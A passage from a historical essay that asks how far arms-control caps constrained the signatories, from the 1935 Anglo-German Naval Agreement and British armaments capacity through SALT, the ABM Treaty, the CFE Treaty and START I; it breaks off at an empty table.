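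Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain promised to help defend Poland. The German Government said in its memorandum that Britain had removed the basis of the agreement by encircling Germany. The British Government's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939) answered that neither party could end it alone. The notes called the ratio permanent and contained no procedure for leaving, so Germany, unlike Japan in 1934, had no right to leave by giving notice. Germany stopped complying, and Britain then cancelled the forecasts it had sent of its own fleet.

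### Whether the cap ever bound

On the day it denounced the agreement, Germany had finished two modern battleships, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, and three pocket battleships. The five ships' declared weights totaled 82,000 tons, or 45 percent of the 1935 battleship allowance. Germany's first heavy cruiser entered service the day after Hitler's speech. Germany had also launched one aircraft carrier, which it never completed.

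Two larger battleships, the *Bismarck* and the *Tirpitz*, were afloat but unfinished. They would have raised Germany's declared total to 152,000 tons, closer to the limit of 183,750 tons. All seven ships were heavier than Germany admitted, and at their real weights they would have used almost the entire limit by 1941. By then, however, Britain's new battleships would have raised the limit.

The cap came closest to restricting German construction of heavy cruisers and submarines. According to the British memorandum, Germany's quota allowed it no more than five cruisers with 8-inch guns, and it had already begun all five. But the Z Plan, drawn up without regard to the quota, also called for five. The German announcement of December 1938 suggests that the 45 percent limit on submarines was becoming too low, but Germany could lift that limit itself and did so four months before leaving the agreement.

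The cap therefore does not seem to have prevented Germany from finishing any ship by April 1939. It might have affected orders first, because a battleship begun in 1938 would not be ready until the early 1940s, but Hitler ordered his six new battleships while the agreement was in force. The navy laid down the first of them only in July 1939, and the shortage of yards and designers explains the delay better than respect for the agreement does. When war began that September, work had barely started on the Z Plan's new ships, and the navy soon dropped most of them for more urgent needs.

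Under the cost formula, the agreement barely restricted Germany between 1935 and 1939. It would probably have become a significant restriction in the mid-1940s if the Z Plan had gone ahead. That prospect gave Hitler a reason to leave eventually, but he could have kept building under the agreement for about three more years. He left in April 1939 because of the quarrel over Poland.

### France goes over its limit

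Britain signed without consulting France, which was trying to hold Britain and Italy together against German rearmament. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, notes that critics have often blamed the agreement for damaging this common front, and that it embittered relations between London and Paris. The French government argued that Britain had no legal right to release Germany from the naval clauses of Versailles. It also objected because Germany's new battleship allowance was slightly higher than the 175,000 tons France had accepted at Washington.

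France was still bound by the older treaties, which let it begin no more than 70,000 tons of new battleships before 1937. It had already started the *Dunkerque* and the *Strasbourg*, at 26,500 tons each, when it laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu* in October 1935, bringing the total to 88,000 tons. In December 1936, a few weeks before the limits expired, it began the *Jean Bart*, which raised the total to 123,000 tons. When Britain objected, the French government pointed to the agreement with Germany, which Britain had made without regard for its treaty partners.

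The Anglo-German agreement gave France a convenient justification for building, but France had other reasons. Italy had begun two 35,000-ton battleships in 1934, a year before the *Richelieu*, and France would have wanted to match them even without the agreement. The 70,000-ton allowance France had not used by 1930 was too small once it faced new Italian and German battleships, and the government broke the limit instead of waiting 14 months for it to lapse.

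### What the building holiday did to British industry

In Britain, the limits on building warships had reduced industry's capacity to build them. Almost any shipyard could make a hull, but only a few firms could make heavy guns, gun turrets or thick armour, which had almost no civilian buyers. Apart from the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, Britain started no battleships between 1922 and 1936, so these firms had little work.

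As early as 1926, a member of Parliament said that the Washington treaty had left Britain needing only one of its five armour plants (Hansard, 1926). The navy minister, William Bridgeman, replied that the Admiralty was giving each maker a share of the orders, at prices that covered the extra cost of producing small quantities. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* describes how severely the aftermath of the First World War affected four Sheffield steel companies that had made armour, shells and gun forgings, mostly for the navy.

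Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, reproduces a 1933 government survey of twelve arms companies that had been active in 1914. Three had closed, and Vickers had absorbed Armstrong Whitworth. Most of the others had stopped arms work or kept only small orders. Vickers was the only one that could still take large orders of every kind. A second list from the same month shows how many private firms could make each part of a warship:

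| Part | Private firms in 1933 |
|---|---|
| Engines | 13 |
| Hulls | 11 |
| Armour | 3 |
| Heavy guns | 2 |
| Gun turrets | 1 |

Before the First World War, Armstrong Whitworth and the Coventry Ordnance Works had also made heavy turrets. In 1914 Britain was racing to outbuild Germany, so some of this capacity would have become surplus in peacetime anyway. But depending on a single turret maker was a serious weakness, because turrets and guns could account for 40 percent of a warship's cost, and the rest of the ship was of little use without them.

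The shipbuilders also reduced competition among themselves. From 1926 the main warship yards belonged to a secret Warshipbuilders' Committee, which Miller describes as a cartel that fixed prices. A separate scheme, National Shipbuilders Security, bought surplus yards and closed them. These arrangements helped the remaining firms survive but left the Admiralty with fewer yards and higher bills when it wanted to expand.

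Britain laid down the battleships *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired. The *King George V* was not complete until December 1940, almost four years later. Before the First World War, yards had built the *Queen Elizabeth* in a little over two years. The new ship's greater size and complexity explain some of the difference, but waiting for turrets also delayed it. The Admiralty had to order the guns too early to wait for Japan's answer on the 14-inch limit.

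Armour was also scarce. In November 1938 the Admiralty asked the cabinet for permission to order another 2,200 tons from Czechoslovakia, where it had already ordered about 15,000. The total exceeded the weight of armour on one of the new battleships. Britain was relying on a country that had just lost its border regions to Germany under the Munich agreement, and German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March.

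### The treaties, the Treasury and the slump

The 1933 list suggests that the lack of battleship orders did more damage than the slump in world trade. The slump mainly hurt firms that built merchant ships, and Britain still had eleven private builders of warship hulls. The greatest scarcity was in turrets, guns and armour, which depended on battleship orders. John Brown, a Clydeside shipbuilder, earned about half its profits between the wars from naval contracts, though these made up only a sixth of the tonnage it launched. The slump did make it harder for companies to keep idle plant going with profits from other work.

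It's harder to say whether there would have been more orders without the treaties. There probably would have been in the early 1920s, starting with the four G3 battlecruisers. More orders would have been much less likely by late 1931, when Britain had just left the gold standard and the government was cutting spending. The Treasury would surely have tried to postpone new battleships even if the London treaty had not extended the building holiday.

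Miller mainly blames the cabinet for the later delays. He argues that the officials who planned wartime supply were broadly effective with the means they had, but that ministers did not act early enough on their advice about bottlenecks. As a result, British warships took longer to build and cost more. Chancellors of the Exchequer sometimes replied to the armed services that industry could not deliver what they wanted anyway. They assumed that the government would not interrupt civilian business to make room for arms, an assumption it largely abandoned between 1938 and 1940. Some of the apparent capacity limit in 1935 resulted from budget decisions, because ministers could have paid for new plant and chose not to.

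The naval treaties limited ships but not factories, as Katō Kanji had complained in 1921. Bridgeman's armour orders show that Britain could pay companies to preserve capacity during the building holiday without breaching any treaty. The treaties would also have allowed the cabinet to pay to preserve a second maker of heavy turrets.

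## 1964 to 1986: nuclear limits set near existing forces

In April 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union announced cuts in the production of uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons but did not limit the weapons themselves, the opposite of the approach in the naval treaties. In 1972 they signed their first treaties on missiles and missile defences, with caps close to what each side already had.

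### Surplus uranium

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has a high concentration of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. President Lyndon Johnson began cutting production of both in January 1964. Smith (1964) reported for United Press International that Johnson announced lower federal spending, a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium and the closure of four plutonium reactors in one speech. On 20 April Johnson added a further cut, spread over four years. *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives the combined reductions as 40 percent for enriched uranium and 20 percent for plutonium. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, made parallel announcements.

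Three days later Johnson (1964), in *The President's News Conference*, called the materials "unneeded" and stressed that the three governments had not made an agreement. He described the policy as "restraint by mutual example." The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a later history of the American stockpile, supports his description:

| Year | US output of highly enriched uranium (tonnes) |
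|---|---|
| 1959 (peak) | 101.9 |
| 1963 | 85.5 |
| 1964 | 64.6 |
| 1965 | 21.4 |
| 1966 | 11.9 |

Output of highly enriched uranium fell by 75 percent between 1963 and 1965, much more than the 40 percent cut Johnson had announced, though his figure may also have covered less enriched uranium for power stations. According to the Department of Energy, the plants had met defence needs by 1964 and stopped making uranium for weapons that year. Their later output went to naval, space and research reactors. The yearly figures add up to about 806 tonnes produced by the United States by the end of 1964, out of an eventual total of 1,045 tonnes.

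The government had also scheduled the January reactor closures before offering them as a diplomatic gesture. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* shows officials discussing whether to invite inspectors to verify closures they had already planned. Under the cost formula, the United States gave up nothing, because it no longer wanted the material.

The Soviet Union gave up a little more on paper. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors, but gave no figure for uranium and wanted to take account of everything the NATO countries produced. He told Johnson that this was "not a disarmament measure."

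Soviet enrichment capacity kept growing. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates each plant's capacity in separative work units, which measure the effort needed to enrich uranium. His estimates add up to about 5 million units a year in 1963 and 13 million by the early 1970s. Some of the new capacity made reactor fuel, so weapons production may have grown more slowly, but the Soviet Union made uranium for weapons until 1988.

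Nobody could check either side's claims. The Americans had suggested opening some closed plants to inspection, but the Soviet ambassador answered that his government's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament," according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

Johnson also wanted a complete halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. In early 1964 he said the two countries had already made explosive force equal to ten tons of TNT for every person on earth. By the end of his presidency, the United States had shut seven of its 14 plutonium reactors and cut uranium-235 production by two-thirds, according to Seaborg's *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still opposed a halt. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Clifford* shows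 that they would judge any future proposal by whether the material in hand would meet forecast weapon requirements, which meant they would accept a cap on production only if they didn't expect it to constrain them.

### Why missile defence was expensive

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems. Radars would detect an incoming warhead and predict its path, and an interceptor missile would destroy it with a nuclear explosion. The American system had two interceptors, the long-range Spartan and the very fast, short-range Sprint, which was meant to destroy any warheads the Spartan missed.

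Adding warheads cost less than defending against them. Suppose a defender wants to fire two interceptors at each warhead, in case one fails. If the attacker adds one missile with three warheads, the defender must buy six more interceptors. In practice it needs more than six, because it doesn't know which target the attacker will choose and must add interceptors at every site it wants to protect. Decoys raise the number further, since the defender may have to shoot at them too.

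The United States had spent about $6 billion on its missile defence system by the time it was ready in 1975, or $60 million for each of its 100 interceptors. The air force has put the price of a Minuteman III missile at about $7 million, or a little over $2 million for each of its three warheads. The comparison is rough and overstates the cost of adding interceptors, because the $6 billion includes research and radars that would not have to be bought again. Even so, the defence would have had to become many times cheaper to cost less than the warheads it was meant to stop.

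Supporters of missile defence had a reasonable argument that defending missile silos could be worthwhile even if the interceptors missed often. A city is lost if a single warhead gets through, but a country with hundreds of silos needs only some of them to survive in order to retaliate.

Robert McNamara, Johnson's defense secretary, doubted that any system could stop a large Soviet attack. In 1967 he nevertheless announced Sentinel, a thin defense of American cities meant mainly to counter the small force China was expected to build. Sentinel would cost about $5 billion, while a heavy defense against the Soviet Union would have cost perhaps $40 billion. The Vietnam War was already expensive, with a supplementary request of $14.7 billion for fiscal year 1967.

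Residents of the cities Sentinel was supposed to protect did not want nuclear interceptors nearby. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would have 12 sites and defend mainly missile silos. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it.

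Congress kept reducing the plan. It approved the first two sites, at missile bases in North Dakota and Montana, but in 1970 it refused to fund the wider defence of the population, leaving only sites near silos. When Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972, the army was building at those two sites.

### The ABM Treaty

The two governments had been negotiating since 1969 in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The Soviet side wanted to deal with missile defence first, and the Americans would not settle that without also limiting offensive missiles. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the two sides agreed on an outline in May 1971 after secret talks outside the official delegations. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the ABM Treaty and an agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972.

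The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of* summarises the main terms, which let each side defend its capital and one area of missile silos with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither country could join them into a regional defence. The treaty also limited radars, which took longer to build than interceptors and were the hardest part of a national system to hide.

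In July 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that cut the allowance to one site each:

| | Sites | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in the 1972 treaty | 2 | 200 |
| Cap after the 1974 protocol | 1 | 100 |
| Soviet system at Moscow, mid-1970s | 1 | 64 |
| American system in North Dakota, 1975 | 1 | 100 |

Neither side had used its second allowance. The Soviet Union had not defended any silos, and Congress would not pay for a site at Washington. The protocol therefore formalized the choices both countries had already made.

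The 1972 treaty stopped one project. It allowed only one site for defending missile silos, and the army had started two, so the government abandoned the one in Montana. Congress might have cancelled that site anyway.

The North Dakota site, near Grand Forks, was fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the army shut it down in February 1976. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Senate approved the protocol in November 1975 and President Gerald Ford ratified it on 19 March 1976. The United States therefore finished ratifying the limit of one defended site after it had shut down its only working one.

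The closure is weaker evidence than it looks that the United States would not have built missile defences even without a treaty. The treaty allowed only a hundred interceptors, which could do little against a Soviet force that was adding warheads, and it ruled out a larger system that might have done more. The cap made the permitted system poor value, and legislators then declined to pay for it. Costlow's view that treaties discourage spending on what they permit fits missile defence fairly well, though cruisers and battleships in the 1930s counted against it.

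In the longer term, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required both countries to give up the option of building a national missile defence if the technology improved. Losing that option mattered little in 1972 but more by the time the United States withdrew in 2002.

### SALT I as a freeze

The agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I, was to last five years. In the letter submitting it to Nixon, the State Department (1972) described it as "limited in scope and time." It left out bombers, of which the United States had many more than the Soviet Union.

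The agreement stopped both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. On submarines, it let each side build more launch tubes only as replacements for older launchers. These are the numbers in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, with totals added:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
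| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet figures included launchers still under construction. To reach 950 submarine tubes, the Soviet Union had to dismantle 210 older launchers, so building up to the submarine limit did not raise its total. The United States could likewise replace its 54 old Titan missiles with submarine tubes.

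The agreement did not ban mobile land-based missiles. The United States stated unilaterally that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), but this did not bind the other side.

### Kissinger's defence of the numbers

Critics in Congress asked why Nixon had accepted 648 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, replied that the freeze halted a Soviet build-up without stopping any American programme. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a briefing paper prepared to help the administration defend the agreement, gives this argument in detail.

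For the United States, the claim was largely correct. The number of American missile launchers had not grown since 1967. Apart from putting multiple warheads on the Poseidon missile, the navy had no active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began. Its next submarine, later called Trident, was due in the 1980s, and the briefing paper estimated that even a crash programme could not deliver it before 1978 or 1979. The freeze would expire before then, in October 1977. The navy could have ordered more submarines of the existing type but preferred to wait for the new one.

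The cap never constrained the United States. When the two governments exchanged data in 1979, the United States still had 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes, as in 1972, and had not used its right to replace the Titans with 54 more tubes.

The claim about the Soviet Union depends on what the country would have built without the agreement. The briefing paper said Soviet yards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, which would give the Soviet Union 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 missiles in five years. If so, the limit of 62 would leave it with 18 to 23 fewer submarines. For land-based missiles, the paper acknowledged that perhaps the Soviet Union "did not intend to go above present numbers," though it now could not do so without breaking the agreement.

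The 1979 data suggest that the two limits worked differently. The Soviet Union had 950 submarine tubes, the maximum allowed, and in the late 1970s it began retiring missile submarines that were only about ten years old to make room for new ones. If the navy had wanted no more launchers, it would probably have kept those boats. The submarine cap seems to have started to constrain the Soviet Union around the time it was supposed to expire.

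On land, new silo construction had already slowed by 1971, and Soviet designers were working on better missiles for the existing silos. The freeze prevented the construction of more silos, which the Soviet government may not have wanted anyway. Kissinger was therefore probably right about submarines but much less clearly right about silos, where the freeze mainly guarded against a change in Soviet plans.

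### More warheads per missile

SALT I counted launchers, so the obvious way to add strength was to put more warheads on each missile. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. After the rocket burns out, a small powered stage changes course slightly between releases, putting each warhead on its own path.

The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement. It planned to put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidons, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The freeze did not restrict the number of warheads. The Soviet Union started deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s. The freeze had stopped it from building more silos for heavy missiles, but the new missile for its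 308 existing heavy silos could carry up to ten warheads.

Pentagon estimates from the period, which include weapons on long-range bombers, show the result:

| Long-range nuclear warheads | 1972 | 1980 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | 61% |
| Soviet Union | about 2,500 | about 6,000 | 140% |

Some later estimates are higher, but the direction is clear. The number of missile launchers in the two countries hardly changed over the same years. Navies had made a similar substitution in the 1920s, when they built treaty cruisers instead of battleships, but here the substitution took place within the capped weapon.

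A ban on multiple warheads would have closed the gap. Each side proposed one in 1970, but in a form the other would not accept. The Americans wanted a ban on testing, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that their engineers could catch up. Neither government pressed the other very hard to compromise. The Americans did not want to give up their lead of about five years, and the Soviet armed forces did not want to stay behind.

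*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center study, concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race" and led to a sizable build-up. It describes the decision on multiple warheads as a mistake by Nixon and Kissinger. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences earlier. Multiple warheads threatened the silos both sides relied on, because one missile could now destroy several others in the ground.

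The agreement explains at most part of the increase. Both countries had started their programmes before 1972, and without SALT I they would probably have added the same warheads and some extra launchers. The United States had justified its programme as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Once the ABM Treaty limited those defences, most of the original reason for thousands of additional warheads was gone, but the US programme continued.

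### SALT II

The unequal limits in SALT I annoyed many senators. The most important was Henry Jackson, a Democrat whom the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes as liberal on domestic issues but a supporter of strong defence budgets. Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, an unusual privilege. Congress adopted Jackson's resolution asking that any future treaty give the two sides equal limits.

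President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped each side at 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and long-range bombers), falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined, including no more than 1,200 of the missiles. (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* applies the 1,320 limit to missiles only.) The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, which closed part of the gap in SALT I.

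| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| Missiles with multiple warheads | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |

Under SALT II, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 delivery vehicles by the end of 1981, but it had plenty of old ones. The United States was 33 over the final limit, but its total included more than 200 bombers in storage. The cap on multiple-warhead missiles let the United States add 154 more and the Soviet Union almost 450. The treaty was more demanding than SALT I, but neither side had to give up much of what it most wanted to keep, and both had room for the weapons they were building.

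Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Each government said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan, who had called it fatally flawed in his 1980 campaign, kept to its limits for more than five years as president. As new Trident submarines entered service, the navy retired older boats to stay within the limits.

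In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on SALT II. He accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty by testing a second new type of land-based missile and by encrypting data from its missile tests. On 28 November the air force put its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service, taking the United States above the treaty's limit of 1,320.

By then the cap constrained American forces, but only slightly. The navy could have retired another old submarine to offset the new bombers, as it had before. The American budget limit had also loosened, with defence spending rising from $134 billion in 1980 to $273 billion in 1986, before adjusting for inflation. The rise explains why the United States had enough new weapons to reach the limit, but Reagan's distrust of the treaty and of Soviet compliance better explains why he chose to exceed it. Even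 if the Senate had approved SALT II, it would have expired at the end of 1985.

### Money, parity and détente

Budget pressure had a stronger effect on missile defence than on offensive missiles. After the tied vote of 1969, American negotiators were offering to limit a programme that Congress might have abandoned anyway. The Soviet government could have waited for that to happen. It signed a treaty instead, which suggests that it doubted the American budget limit would last and feared what American engineers could do with more money.

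The United States had stopped adding offensive missile launchers well before its heaviest spending on Vietnam, because its leaders thought they had enough. They preferred to spend money on accuracy and multiple warheads. In *Competitive Arms Control*, the historian John D. Maurer argues that this preference shaped the talks. (He is not the John Maurer who co-edited the book on the Washington conference.) He finds that Nixon, Kissinger and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, wanted to steer competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. They also had to satisfy officials who wanted cooperation for its own sake and give Congress a coherent reason to keep paying for weapons.

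On this view, the slack in the American cap was deliberate. Maurer later turned the idea into a rule in a study for a Washington research group. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises the rule as avoiding limits on technologies in which the United States has a decisive advantage. SALT I fits this rule because it left out multiple warheads, bombers and accuracy. The American advantage didn't last long. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had learned to put several on one missile, which is why the Soviet total grew faster after 1972.

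Nixon and Kissinger may have cared less about these details than Maurer's account implies. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, describes them as seeking a deal to further détente, their policy of easing relations with the Soviet Union. Nitze cared more about the military balance but was not in charge. The accounts are easier to reconcile if Laird and the Pentagon handled the competitive details while the White House wanted an agreement in time for the Moscow summit.

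Stability was a motive for the ABM Treaty in particular. If neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could shield its cities, neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation, so each had less reason to fear a first strike by the other. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer describes the treaty as serving disarmament, stability and American advantage, which helps explain why people who otherwise disagreed could support it.

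Soviet motives are harder to document, but parity was clearly one of them. The Soviet Union had been far behind the United States in 1962, and a treaty in which the United States accepted the larger number of Soviet launchers gave it the status of an equal. Money may have mattered too. Khrushchev's 1964 message had mentioned "mutual reduction of military budgets" as another case of restraint by example, and the Soviet economy was slowing by the early 1970s.

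But there is little sign that a budget limit held back Soviet missiles in these years. The government replaced much of its land-based missile force with new models in the 1970s and built submarines up to the cap. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, after concluding that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought. Soviet leaders had kept up this spending even though the burden was heavier than American negotiators knew in 1972.

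## 1987 to 2011: Soviet collapse and the reduction treaties

Soviet leaders accepted the cost of their missile programmes throughout the 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, eventually refused to, and by the end of 1988 he was cutting forces without waiting for a treaty. Between 1987 and 2010 Moscow and Washington signed six treaties that reduced their forces, whereas SALT had mostly frozen them. For much of that time Russia could not afford to keep all the weapons the treaties allowed.

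### Estimates of the Soviet military burden

Very few people knew what the Soviet armed forces cost, and it is possible that nobody did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* collected the rival claims of spring 1989:

| Who made the estimate | Military share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defence minister | 3% |
| Gorbachev | 9% |
| CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency | 15–17% |
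| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group | 23–25% |

Yazov's figure left out most of the costs. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, explains that the published defence budget covered little more than the upkeep of the armed forces. The government recorded weapons purchases and military research as spending on the national economy. The CIA ignored the published budget and instead counted the weapons and troops it could observe, estimated a price for each and added these up. Its critics thought it had underestimated the quality and cost of Soviet weapons.

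The estimates of Soviet military spending that Harrison compares range from 2.8 to 17.3 percent of GNP for 1980. Soviet officials eventually admitted to spending 77.3 billion roubles in 1989, between 8 and 9 percent. Dmitri Steinberg, a researcher who questioned statisticians and former defence managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, could not account for more than 133 billion, or about 14 percent. Actual spending was probably between those two figures, since the official one still left out some items. The American share in the mid-1980s was under 7 percent.

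Defence took 14 to 16 percent of Soviet GNP from 1960 to 1990, according to a CIA series that Noren reproduces in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. According to a joint report by the two American agencies, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the share rose by about three percentage points between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The burden was long-standing, but slower economic growth left less new output each year to divide between the army, investment and consumers. Noren finds that military spending grew faster in Gorbachev's first three years and that weapons purchases then fell sharply.

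In 1988 the Soviet Union could still have built more weapons, but its leaders decided to stop paying for them. The economy began to collapse in 1990, after Gorbachev had started cutting arms spending, so Harrison doubts the popular view that the arms race bankrupted the country.

### The cuts of December 1988

Chernyaev (1988), one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, describes how the leadership made the decision in *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary Transcript of Politburo Conversation*. On 3 November Gorbachev asked his colleagues why the country needed an army of six million. He said that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the real figures would destroy his new foreign policy. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, warned that without cuts they would miss the next five-year plan and could not promise higher living standards. Gorbachev agreed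 that the effect on world opinion would be useful but that perestroika, his programme of economic reform, mattered most.

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years, "unilaterally, without relation to the talks" on conventional forces in Europe, according to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). It would also give up 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces.

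Gorbachev's troop cut was about 10 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard to maintain the army's size. The note accompanying the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* observes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have been larger than NATO's. But Gorbachev was prepared to go ahead whether or not the Americans followed, whereas Lloyd George had halted battleship construction in 1919 in the hope that they would.

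### The INF Treaty

A year earlier, Gorbachev and Reagan had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the cap was zero, both countries had to eliminate all the missiles they had in that range. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

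Many of these missiles were nearly new. The Soviet SS-20 had entered service in 1976, and the United States had begun deploying Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe only in 1983. Both governments had paid for their missiles and could have kept them for many years, so how much each gave up under the cap depended on how much it valued them.

The loss was bearable because longer-range missiles, bombers and submarines could hit most of the same targets. The treaty also removed the Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders almost no time to react. This helps explain why they gave up more than two missiles for each American one.

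Money was a background concern in the INF Treaty. The introduction to Chernyaev's *Notes from the Politburo Meeting* (1987) reports that in May 1987 Gorbachev argued that the Western powers wanted the Soviet Union to keep matching them until it was exhausted. Politburo records described in the History News Network's *Records show Gorbachev was willing to go much further* suggest that he would have accepted deeper cuts than the Americans expected. But destroying the missiles saved little, and in November 1988 he listed the treaty among the "little steps" that had not changed the basic situation. The expense of keeping the missiles did not force either side to sign, which makes the treaty a useful exception to Costlow's rule that arms control ratifies decisions already made.

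### Equal ceilings in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) came next. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and it limited any single country to roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its alliance's total:

| | Cap for each alliance | Most one country could hold | Soviet holdings declared in 1990 |
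|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | about 20,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | about 29,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | about 13,900 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | about 6,600 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | about 1,500 |

Because both alliances had the same ceilings, the Soviet-led alliance had to cut more than NATO. The Soviet Union alone had more tanks in the treaty area than its whole alliance was allowed. NATO had about 25,000 tanks, and its richer members met the limit partly by passing newer tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which then scrapped older ones.

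The Soviet figures in the table understate what the army had owned shortly before. In the two years before the signing, it moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. About 16,000 of them were tanks. Many then sat in the open and rusted.

The Soviet Union probably could not have kept its 1988 forces in Europe even without a treaty. New governments in Hungary and Czechoslovakia had already secured the departure of Soviet troops by mid-1991, and the army was due to leave eastern Germany by the end of 1994. Returning units often had neither housing nor garages for their tanks. The treaty recorded a retreat already under way, but it made the retreat harder to reverse and required the army to destroy equipment it might otherwise have stored.

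When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors divided the allowance among themselves, and Russia's share was 6,400 tanks. By the late 1990s it had about 5,500 in the treaty area. A separate regional limit constrained Russia more than this total did. It could keep only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units on the northern and southern edges of Europe, and it exceeded that number during the war in Chechnya. The other parties agreed to loosen the rule in 1996.

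### START I

Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, on 31 July 1991. Like SALT, it limited long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 counted warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads on missiles.

The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many each missile actually carried. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry a dozen bombs. Under these rules, both countries had to cut their counted warheads by more than 40 percent. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)* puts the reduction in actual long-range warheads at only 15 percent for the United States and 25 percent for the Soviet Union.

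START I's most demanding term for the Soviet Union concerned the SS-18, a ten-warhead missile. The Soviet Union had 308 heavy silos for these missiles, with 3,080 warheads in September 1990 according to a count that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, and the treaty halved both numbers. PNND's *START I Treaty* summarises a side letter in which the Soviet government agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years.

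The two countries' declared forces, counted by the START I rules, later moved in different directions:

| | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | Soviet or Russian delivery vehicles | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
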